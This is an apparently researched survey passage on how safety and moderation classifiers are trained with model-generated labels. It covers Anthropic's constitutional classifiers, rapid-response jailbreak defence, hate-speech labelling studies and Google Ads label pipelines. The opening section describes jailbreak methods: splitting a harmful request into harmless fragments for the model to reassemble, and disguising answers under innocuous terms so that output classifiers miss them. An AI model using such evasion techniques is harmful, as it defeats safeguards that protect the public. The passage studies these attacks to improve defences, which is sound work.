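Anthropic continued to pay people to attack its classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses they found. Attackers exploited the first by spreading a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of a longer text and having the model reassemble it. They exploited the second by having the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so a classifier that saw only the answer would find nothing harmful in it.

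Better labels cannot solve the second problem, which is close to the perfect mimicry that Kantchelian and colleagues described. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They used their ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude computes those numbers anyway. When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores.

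The table compares the four systems. An attack is "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Costs are relative to the older design, which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
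| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost has clearly fallen by a large amount. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt older design, which refused 0.073%.

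The gain in robustness is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. This estimate assumes the attempts are independent, which is generous. The researchers also changed some questions and rewards between tests, and the systems guarded different versions of Claude.

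Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme had also found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Two kinds of model label on the same data

In a rare comparison of label sources, Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe once on labels fixed by the rules and once on scores from a teacher, a larger classifier that had itself learned from generated data. The two versions performed about equally well. Since the teacher had learned from the same kind of data, its scores probably contained much the same errors as the rule-fixed labels, so the result is weak evidence about teachers trained on other kinds of data.

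Either way, one label covers a whole exchange, which is a problem for a system that must decide while the model is still writing the answer. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give forbidden instructions. The paragraph then appears in the training data once as forbidden and once as harmless, so ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5.

The researchers dealt with this by giving the positions in the text different weights. If z is the probe's score at a position, averaged over the last 16 tokens (short pieces of text) and positive when the probe leans towards "forbidden", then

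weight of a position = exp(z) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all positions).

A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In the forbidden answer, the harmless opening has a low score, so its wrong label does little damage. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm counts heavily, and training corrects it. Without this weighting and the averaging of scores, more attacks got through.

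### Rapid response: one attack becomes a thousand examples

When attackers find a way past a classifier, the developer needs training data that resembles the new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one observed example could be enough. Their best method worked like this:

1. Someone identifies a successful attack.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it, then writes similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 per strategy.
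3. The developer retrains the classifier on the original, the variants and a set of harmless prompts.
4. The developer resets the threshold so that the classifier refuses as many prompts as before.

They tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three language models guarded by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. After one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of altered versions, such as those with a different code or added misspellings, fell more than 15-fold. More examples generally lowered the success rates further.

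Most of the benefit depended on the generated variants. After retraining on only copies of the one observed attack, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the training data also included the variants. Another method, which had a model write text patterns to filter out attacks, also did very well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on altered ones.

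Rapid response could help a self-trained detector that recognises only a few copies of a new attack, because the variants it generates from those copies add hundreds of mostly correct "forbidden" labels. It would also generate variants of a planted or mistaken example, which makes step 1 a target for poisoning.

These results are from 2024 and cover only the models and attacks of that time, and the test favoured the defence in some ways. The researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained classifier and responded to it. The harmless prompts used for training and for measuring refusals both came from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped keep refusals low.

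The method also works only if someone notices the first attack quickly. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to harms that take many exchanges with the model, because the developer then has time to fix the weakness. If a single answer could do great damage, the fix would come too late.

Anthropic later adopted the idea. When it introduced stricter protections called ASL-3, it said it believed it could fix jailbreaks rapidly by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. A later Anthropic document mentions "a range of rapid response options" with different trade-offs, along with a bug bounty and the monitoring of public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. These are the company's descriptions of its own tools, and the measured reductions come from the 2024 experiment.

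### When the policy changes

Generated data has a clear advantage when the rules change. Suppose a platform with 50,000 human-labelled posts bans gambling advertisements. Reviewers have to find and relabel the posts that are now forbidden, and a keyword search will miss those that never mention gambling directly. If the policy exempts state lotteries, reviewers also have to check the lottery posts.

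With generated data, the developer adds gambling advertisements to the restricted list and state lotteries to the permitted list, and has the model write examples of both. If each old example is stored with the rule that produced it, software can delete those that contradict the new policy. A change that would take reviewers weeks might then take a day or two, most of it computing time.

When Sharma and colleagues moved from broader weapons rules to the chemical weapons rules, they generated new training data. They report that they fixed weaknesses during development without collecting data by hand. They did not time these updates or compare them with relabelling.

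Rewriting the rulebook leaves some old judgements in place. The pool of harmless prompts from contractors may contain items that the new rules forbid, so it needs review like any other human-labelled data. The model used to build the classifier can also retain old rules. Sharma and colleagues got their best results when they started from a model without safety training. They suspect that a safety-trained model has already learned its own idea of harm, such as that all talk of explosives is dangerous, and that this conflicts with narrower rules.

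A new rule can also be vague. If it is unclear whether "gambling" includes paid prize draws, the model that writes the examples will choose an interpretation, perhaps a different one from one example to the next. Human labellers face the same uncertainty, but their disagreements are visible, whereas the developer has to read a sample of the generated examples to find out how the model interpreted the rule.

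### Whether a fixed rulebook can follow drift

One might object that a rulebook is current only when it is finished. Live traffic keeps changing, and a classifier that never trains on that traffic cannot learn from the changes. Self-training and human labelling at least start from what users are sending now.

The objection is weaker for new disguises than for new topics. The rules describe forbidden content, and instructions for making a weapon remain forbidden in any style or language. The good results on held-out techniques partly support this. But the training data also contains a list of known disguises, which goes out of date. Attackers in the public challenge found a combination that worked in less than a week.

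A constitution doesn't cover a new topic until someone adds a rule for it. Without a rule for gambling, it would leave the same gap as Sangfor's training data did. Adding the rule is quick, but someone has to notice that it is missing. When the constitution lacks rules that allow new harmless uses, the gap shows up as refusals and complaints.

Rule updates and rapid response both deal with known failures. Neither would have fixed the output classifier that couldn't detect disguised answers, because the fix required a new design. Human red teaming exposed the weakness, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that red teaming must continue alongside synthetic tests, since developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can overfit to a limited set of cases.

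The evidence on drift is also indirect. Unlike the malware research, neither paper measured how much an unchanged classifier declined over a year. The final system's refusal rate comes from a single month, December 2025. The chemistry of weapons changes unusually slowly, whereas the wording of hate speech or spam can change within weeks, so a rulebook for those would need more frequent attention.

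### What people still do

Almost nobody labels individual training examples in this method, but developers have to write the rules. Rules about weapons require expert knowledge to distinguish ordinary chemistry from dangerous help. One poorly drawn rule can mislabel thousands of examples, far more than a single mistake by a human annotator would.

People also find most of the serious misses. Besides the bounty participants, government testers from the US and UK evaluated several versions before release, according to Anthropic. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon says their findings led to changes to both the design and individual filters.

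People supply the attacks in the final tests, but models do much of the grading, and these models made mistakes. In the public challenge, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic's staff had to check its records to see whether this had changed any results.

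## Hate speech labelled by people and by language models

Researchers have compared hate speech classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on labels from language models. Sharma and colleagues did not make this comparison for their own classifiers. People often disagree about how to label hate speech. The same comment can look like an attack on immigrants to one reader and like criticism of immigration policy to another.

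### German comments with two sources of labels

For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. A language model picked out the 25,974 comments about immigration, and the task was to find those hostile to immigrants.

In a pilot, ten crowd workers answered whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several labellers, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers therefore asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes.

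Six crowd workers then labelled 5,000 comments. Three or six people judged each of 1,200 comments, and the majority decided the label. The researchers used 15% of these to decide when to stop training and the rest for testing. The other 3,800 comments got one judgement each and became the human-labelled training set. An expert relabelled 120 of the 1,200 comments and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them.

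Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, answered the same two questions for the whole pool. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on each set of labels, ten times each with different random seeds. The table shows average macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the rarer hostile class counts as much as the other.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
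|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With 3,800 training labels from each source, GPT-5.2's labels produced clearly better results than human labels on ModernGBERT and about equal results on the other three classifiers. Qwen3.5's labels produced slightly worse results than human labels on all four. With 24,774 labels, GPT-5.2's labels scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than human labels on three classifiers, while human labels remained better on german-bert.

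The 3,800 human labels cost $316, and GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool for $28. At the same price per human label, labelling all 24,774 training comments would have cost about $2,000. The experiment did not include that full set of human labels, so it shows which source is better for a small budget, but not which is better at the larger volume.

The human-trained classifiers probably performed worse because each training comment was judged by only one person. Crowd workers often disagreed about the same comment, and in the main round one worker marked 37% of comments as hostile while three others marked about 16% or 17%. The classifiers learned from these inconsistent labels but were tested against majority votes. Three judgements per comment would have produced cleaner labels, but the same money would have covered only about 1,270 comments.

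GPT-5.2's labels were also noisy. Among the 5,000 comments, the crowd confirmed only 61% of those the model marked as hostile. Like Cloudmark's spam decisions, such labels can still be useful if many of the errors are random.

The wording of the task also affected classifier scores. When GPT-5.2 labelled comments with a single question instead of two, classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. Comments about welfare and economic competition show why. With one question, the model marked far more of them as hostile than people did (a gap of 28.7 percentage points), apparently because the comments combined a mention of immigrants with a negative tone. The gap shrank to 0.7 points when the model was asked two questions.

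### Little gain from choosing comments

Active learning made a large difference in spam and malware detection, but not here. Hakimi and colleagues started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, using four selection rules. Two rules selected comments that the classifier was uncertain about, and two selected a varied set. None reliably did better than random choice, with either human or model labels. The most consistent rule, which selected the most uncertain comments, raised the final score with human labels by 0.002 to 0.026, depending on the classifier.

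Filtering for immigration had already selected many hostile comments. They made up more than a fifth of the pool, so even a random sample contained plenty of them. Choosing which comments to label might help more in an unfiltered stream, where hostile comments are rarer. The pool and the test set also came from the same period, so there was no drift for the chosen labels to correct, and the experiment cannot show how either kind of classifier would do on later comments.

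### Similar scores, different mistakes

On the test set, the classifiers trained on human labels each produced 118 to 150 false alarms and missed 65 to 77 hostile comments. Those trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels produced 111 to 124 false alarms and missed 55 to 79. Both groups made about two false alarms for every miss, while the classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels made more than three.

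Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They assigned a probability above 0.9 to 11–30% of their errors when trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% when trained on Qwen3.5's, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Platforms that send only low-confidence decisions to moderators would therefore catch fewer of these errors. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since the comparison used 24,774 model labels and 3,800 human ones.

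Both models marked comments about border control as hostile about 50 percentage points more often than people did, even with two questions. These comments were too few to affect the overall scores, so an operator who looked only at those scores would miss the problem. A platform that used such labels could remove ordinary arguments for stricter borders.

### Bengali comments and missing hate

Language models can also miss hate speech that people recognise. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six social platforms. People then labelled 500 of the comments under the same criteria and marked 46 as hateful. Of those 500, Claude marked 26, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. The average was 14, so even if all of those labels were correct, the average model missed about 70% of the hateful comments.

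Pramanik and colleagues blame the instruction to answer "No" when a comment was ambiguous. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human labellers had the same rule. The single-question prompt for the German comments also contained a similar rule, and GPT-5.2 still marked too many comments as hostile. The prompt for the Bengali comments also instructed the models to prefer neutral labels where appropriate, and it supplied the comments in bulk as a spreadsheet. The models may also understand Bengali slang and irony less well.

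A little algebra shows how such a bias passes to the trained classifier. Let p be the true probability that a comment with certain features is hateful. Let r be the share of hateful comments that the teacher model marks as hateful, and f the share of harmless ones that it marks as hateful. A classifier that learns the teacher's labels perfectly will give the comment the score

score = r × p + f × (1 − p).

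If the teacher finds 30% of hateful comments and raises no false alarms, then r is 0.3 and f is 0. Even a certainly hateful comment scores 0.3, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 never flags anything. More labels from the same teacher don't help, because they only bring the classifier closer to the wrong score.

If the teacher misses every kind of hate equally often, the operator can compensate by lowering the threshold, since hateful comments still score higher than harmless ones. But if the teacher labels 60% of open insults as hateful and only 5% of veiled ones, a veiled insult scores 0.05, the same as a comment with a one in twelve chance of being an open insult. No threshold can catch the veiled insult without also flagging the other comment, so the classifier has in effect learned to treat veiled insults as harmless.

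Pramanik and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers on the model labels. The best scored a macro-F1 of 0.77 for hate speech against labels from the same models. On the 500 human-labelled comments, the three classifiers they tested scored only 0.48 or 0.49. A program that always answered "not hateful" would also score 0.48. However, the classifiers did just as badly against Claude's labels for the same comments, so the labelling models' bias cannot be the only cause of the low scores.

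### People choose the teachers

LionGuard 2 is a classifier that the Singapore government uses to screen text going into and out of its chatbots and other services. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, describe a mixed design in which people decide which language models may supply the labels:

1. Six people and six language models label a common sample.
2. A statistical procedure called the Alt-Test leaves out one person at a time. It checks whether a model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the missing person did.
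3. The three models closest to the people (Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) label all the training texts.
4. The developers discard every text on which the three models disagree.
5. They train a small classifier on the rest.

The final training set had 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. On a test in Singlish, the local mix of English, Chinese and Malay, LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1%, and the best of the commercial and open systems scored 69.6%. The same four researchers built that test, so it may suit their definitions of harm. They didn't train a version on human labels for comparison.

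The source of the training texts made a large difference. A classifier trained only on local comments averaged 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on public English datasets. Generated text lowered performance in one case. When the team added Malay and Tamil machine translations to a Singlish training set, the F1 score on a Tamil test fell from 50.9% to 23.1%. The team suspects that the translation model lost the toxicity of some comments or misunderstood their context, which would leave harmless sentences labelled "harmful".

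Retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, so new labels can reach the running service quickly. The developers plan to monitor performance and retrain as local needs change. They would also need to repeat the first two steps from time to time, because the model's labels may stop matching people's as slang changes.

Discarding texts without a consensus worked better than taking a majority vote. But the discarded texts are probably the hard ones, like the apps on which antivirus programs disagreed, so the classifier is trained on fewer borderline comments. And when all three models make the same mistake, the text stays in the training data with the wrong label.

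### Whose judgement becomes the label

Each of these designs has to combine several opinions into one label. In the German experiment, six people judged the comment "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a far-right party). All six said it referred to immigrants, but only four thought it portrayed them negatively. The majority vote labelled it "hostile", the same label a unanimous vote would have given it.

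The minority isn't necessarily mistaken. The worker who marked the most comments as hostile marked 65% of those about welfare and economic competition, while the others marked between 18% and 33%. On many other topics, this worker's rate was close to theirs. A majority vote almost completely removes this worker's view of welfare comments. If the training set instead keeps the votes as proportions, the comment about Ukrainians gets a label of 0.67, and a classifier can learn that people disagree about such comments.

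Hakimi and colleagues checked their results in a related way, by replacing the majority labels in the test set with probabilities estimated from the individual votes. GPT-5.2's larger training set still led on the same three classifiers, so its advantage doesn't depend on how they settled disagreements in the test set.

With a single teacher model, there are no votes to keep. The labels are more consistent, which may be one reason GPT-5.2's labels trained classifiers so well, but the classifier learns only one set of judgements. Using several models adds less variety than using several people. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, compared six language models with 34 crowd workers on posts about the 2024 US election. The average Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 for the best combinations of models and 0.62 for the best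 sets of human labels.

Models can agree closely and still be wrong, since they may share the same mistakes. In the Bengali dataset, the four models almost always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, but they agreed no better than chance on which comments were sarcastic.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models texts that several people had rated on a scale for hate, violence or offensiveness, and counted how often a model's rating matched none of the human ones. On these unmatched ratings, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A developer who accepts a teacher model's labels only when the teacher is confident could therefore still accept some that no human rater agrees with.

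They also compared the models with groups of annotators in the one dataset with a balanced mix of backgrounds. If a model resembled all groups equally, about 25% of each group would be in the quarter of annotators most similar to it. The share was between 21% and 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and between 28% and 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These figures come from profiles of the models' behaviour on three other datasets. Profiles from the balanced dataset itself gave different patterns for different models, so the evidence for a general bias is weak.

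A platform could label comments according to the judgement of its own policy staff, the average user or the people a comment targets. Each choice gives a different training set, and collecting more labels cannot settle whose judgement should count. Some companies rely on experts, as Google did when it compared a few hundred expert labels with 100,000 crowd labels for its advertising policies.

### Writing text to fool the classifier

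None of the people who wrote the comments in these experiments were trying to get past the classifiers under test, but an older line of research hires people to do that. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with a classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Trained annotators typed in text to try to make the classifier fail, and saw its decision immediately. Other annotators checked the labels, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the new material after each round.

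| Round | What the annotators wrote | Entries | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything that might fool the classifier | 11,157 | 65% |
| 2 | Text aimed at known weaknesses, and altered versions with the opposite label | 9,996 | 50% |
| 3 | Text based on real hateful posts, and altered versions | 9,950 | 50% |
| 4 | More text based on real posts, and altered versions | 10,152 | 50% |

Annotators changed as little as possible when they altered a sentence. They might make a hateful sentence harmless by replacing "black people" with "the local council". A classifier that relies only on hostile words will misclassify one of the two versions, so training on both teaches it to consider the target as well. The permitted list in Anthropic's constitution has a similar purpose.

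Vidgen and colleagues reported in the abstract of their paper's first version that the classifier's error rate on text annotators wrote to fool it fell from 72.1% in the first round to 35.8% in the last, after three rounds of retraining. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate speech classifiers, rose from 60% to 95%.

Changes to the rules may explain part of the fall in the error rate. In the second round, some annotators found a sentence pattern that worked and submitted it repeatedly with different groups' names. The researchers then banned such templates. They also found that the classifier had partly learned the habits of their small team. It did well on new text by annotators whose earlier entries were in the training set, but substantially worse on text by other annotators. A deployed classifier won't have trained on text by its real opponents, so the researchers included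 text from held-out annotators in all later tests.

New examples can easily have too little effect on a classifier when they are added to a large old training set. To prevent this, Vidgen and colleagues repeated the first-round data five times when they trained the next classifier, and the second-round data a hundred times.

The method also works for narrower weaknesses. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) applied it to hate expressed with emoji, which existing classifiers often missed. Training on 5,912 entries from adversarial rounds made classifiers substantially better at detecting emoji-based hate, and they remained good at detecting hate in plain text. People supplied both the text and the labels, so these experiments cannot show whether a language model could have written equally useful attacks.

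### Words newer than the teacher

People who want to avoid moderation often invent new words or give old ones a second meaning. If a teacher model doesn't recognize the hateful meaning, it will probably label the post harmless, and the classifier will learn to treat the word as harmless.

Context can sometimes reveal what an unfamiliar slang term means. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) describes a test that gives language models tweets about opioids with invented slang terms. The models cannot have learned these terms in training, so they have to infer from the rest of the tweet that it concerns drugs. A fixed list of slang would miss the terms until someone added them. The test probably favours the models, though, because a dealer who expects moderation can also leave out the context.

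Recent models make different mistakes, even when given help. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested them on Chinese reviews that hide criticism in coded phrases like the one in the title, using a prompt that defined coded language and gave examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and a small Qwen model had the highest precision (the share of flagged reviews that were in fact coded). A platform that switches the model that labels its training data may therefore unintentionally change its classifier's balance of misses and false alarms.

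*New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) uses web search to help language models judge newly coined Chinese words. It argues that moderation systems need current knowledge but that frequent retraining is impractical. Search can help once people have discussed a word in public, but it is less likely to help with a term that only a small group understands.

Operators can also put the missing knowledge into the teacher's instructions. *IYKYK* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers asked a language model for the hidden meanings of 300 dog whistles, phrases that sound innocent to outsiders but carry a hateful message for insiders. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. Operators can quickly add a new term to a prompt and relabel last month's posts, but someone has to discover the term first. In another study cited there, researchers used software to find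 candidate words based on who used them and when, and had experts decide which ones belonged to an extremist group's private vocabulary.

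## Google Ads: a few hundred expert labels against 100,000 crowd labels

Google has compared crowd workers with its policy experts as sources of training labels for classifiers that find forbidden ads. Google says it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025. According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, trained reviewers decide the cases that the company's software cannot settle, and their decisions help build later training sets.

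In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe a way to train on a few hundred expert labels instead of 100,000 crowd labels. Their main reason for using fewer labels was concept drift, which can force a team to collect a completely new training set.

### How the loop works

1. The team gives a language model a description of the forbidden content, such as clickbait, and asks it about every ad in a large pool. Its answers serve as provisional labels. Fewer than 1% of the ads really are clickbait, and the model misses many of them because it has not yet been trained for the task.
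2. Software groups the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, then separately does the same for those labelled "harmless".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a harmless one, the software picks out pairs of ads that lie very close together but have opposite labels.
4. Experts judge both ads in each pair. If there are too many pairs, those that cover more of the pool take priority.
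5. The team randomly divides the experts' labels into a training set and a test set, and fine-tunes the model on the training set.
6. The loop repeats with the updated model until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Suppose the model labels "This one trick halved my heating bill" as clickbait and "One small change halved my heating bill" as harmless. The experts decide that both are clickbait, because a reader has to click to find out what the trick or change is. The model then trains on one confirmed label and one correction. If the second ad had read "Loft insulation halved my heating bill", the experts would have confirmed both labels, and the pair would have trained the model to distinguish ads that name the method from ads that withhold it.

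The model's own labels determine only which ads the experts see and never enter the training set, so the model cannot poison its own training data with them. The method can also catch a confident mistake if a similar ad has the opposite label, much as the contrastive malware detector does with neighbouring apps. But if the model labels every example of a new kind of clickbait as harmless, there may be no clickbait cluster nearby, in which case none of the examples reach the experts.

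Pinterest's way of choosing items for its experts could help with this problem. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to the existing expert-labelled set. Pinterest sends the items with low estimates to its experts first, because they are unlike anything already in the set. It uses the experts' labels to test its labellers and models.

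### What the experiment found

Even policy experts disagree about some ads, so Krause and Chang did not treat any label as the truth. They used Cohen's kappa, which does for two labellers what Fleiss' kappa did for the crowd workers in the German experiment:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If experts label 95% of ads harmless, a model that labels every ad harmless matches the experts on 95% of ads, but its kappa is 0.

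The experiment covered two tasks, one harder than the other in that experts disagreed on it more. It used two small language models from Google's Gemini family, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Krause and Chang fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, around 95% of them "harmless". They compared these versions with ones trained through the expert loop, which ran for six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one.

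| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads for training | 400–450 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled ads for testing | about 250 | about 150 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowd → expert labels | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd → expert labels | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.38 |

About 40% of the expert-labelled ads were forbidden. If two labellers each mark 40% of ads as forbidden, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappas of 0.36, 0.56 and 0.81 then correspond to agreement on about 69%, 79% and 91% of ads. The larger model improved substantially on the easier task but remained well short of the experts. On both tasks, it agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did.

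The smaller model's performance barely changed, although it needed far fewer labels. It may have been too small to learn the finer distinctions the experts made.

The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no kappa values. In the experiments, the training sets were 220 to 400 times smaller. The saving in money would be less, because two experts judged each ad. On the easier task, about 650 ads for training and testing would require 1,300 judgements. The crowd labels would be cheaper overall only if an expert judgement cost more than 77 times as much as a crowd label.

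### Better labels, better choices or better balance

The expert loop changed label quality, the choice of ads and the class balance all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

The crowd labels were clearly worse on the ads that the experts also judged. But the loop had selected those ads because they were confusing, and crowd workers probably agreed with experts more often on ordinary ads. The kappas of 0.59 and 0.41 may therefore understate the quality of the 100,000 training labels.

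Class balance could explain some of the improvement. The crowd-labelled sets contained about 5,000 ads marked as forbidden, compared with 100 to 180 in the expert training sets, but forbidden ads made up only 5% of the crowd data. A model trained on such data can do well by strongly favouring the "harmless" label. Krause and Chang could easily have tested this by discarding most of the harmless ads from the crowd data and retraining. The imbalance may also have made the labels worse. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) found from their work on offensive ads at Google that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they see is harmless.

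Measuring the benefit of choosing confusing pairs would have required a comparison with expert labels for randomly chosen ads. But if 1% of ads are forbidden, 400 random ads would include only about four forbidden ones. A fairer test would draw equal numbers at random from the ads the model had labelled forbidden and those it had labelled harmless.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Hakimi and colleagues found no selection rule that reliably beat random choice for German comments. *LAUD* (2025), which fine-tuned language models to classify product names, reports that choosing informative items improved precision by up to 12% over random selection.

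The test ads were selected in the same way as the expert training ads, so the expert-trained models had trained on the kind of borderline ads used in the test, while the crowd-trained models had trained mostly on ordinary ads. The kappas also don't measure how the models would perform on live traffic, where fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait and a model whose training ads were 40% forbidden might flag too many. Sangfor's jailbreak guardrail performed worse when trained only on hard examples than when trained on both hard and easy ones.

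The test sets were also small. With 150 ads, and again assuming that 40% are marked as forbidden, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of about ±0.15. The larger model's gain is therefore less certain on the harder task than on the easier one.

Krause and Chang say that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. The experts on the harder task reached only 0.78, but their labels still appeared to help the larger model, so 0.8 is probably best treated as a rule of thumb. All these figures are Google's own, and they are hard for outsiders to check because Krause and Chang don't name the two policies or describe the ads in detail.

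In a separate study of label quality, Tian and colleagues compared several labellers with experts on adult content at Pinterest, using one non-expert as the baseline. The majority vote of three non-experts was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the baseline. GPT-5, with a prompt designed to balance false positives and false negatives, was 0.9 points more accurate than the baseline. It caught 13.5 points more of the forbidden content, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a similar prompt, caught 22.5 points more, but its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher.

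Tian and colleagues conclude that language models are about as good as one non-expert and worse than experts. The test set deliberately included many rare and borderline items, so the error rates would differ on ordinary content. They also didn't train classifiers on the different labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much label quality contributed to Google's result.

### Copying one decision to similar ads

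Google has to review far more ads than the hundreds that experts can judge or the hundreds of thousands that a language model can. An earlier system covered more ads by copying decisions from one image to similar ones. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested that system on a policy that restricts nudity and sexually suggestive content.

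The system started with 400 million images collected over 30 days. It selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a record of violations, or scored highly on an older classifier. It then removed duplicates and inactive ads and took a varied sample. A language model reviewed the remaining 400,000 images, about 0.1% of the total, and the system copied the model's decisions to near-duplicates.

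Copying doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The whole system labelled about twice as many images as an older type of model did, with higher precision. It helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy.

The method is well suited to countering a common form of evasion. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace and Dogra, 2024) reports that some advertisers submit many similar ads in the hope that a few will get through. Copying applies the same decision to all of them, unless the advertiser changes each image enough that it no longer counts as a near-duplicate. Such variation is becoming easier to produce with generative AI, which scammers use to create deceptive ads at scale, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*.

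A looser definition of "near-duplicate" would catch more variants but would also spread labels to ads that should have a different one. If the language model mislabels a swimwear photo that 300 shops use in almost the same form, the mistake spreads to all 300 ads.

The labelled images also guide the search for the next candidates. An error does less harm in this search, because the language model reviews the candidates before they get a label. But the search tends to stay close to known violations, so a new kind of violation from a new account may go unnoticed if the older classifier gives it a low score.

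### Looking up earlier cases

Retrieval lets a new label take effect without retraining. For each new ad, software searches a library of labelled cases and adds the most similar ones to the language model's prompt. Suppose a new scam offers refunds for cancelled concerts. Once analysts have added 20 examples to the library, the prompt for the next such ad will include some of them, labelled "forbidden". *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of system lets Google act against new types of violation within days.

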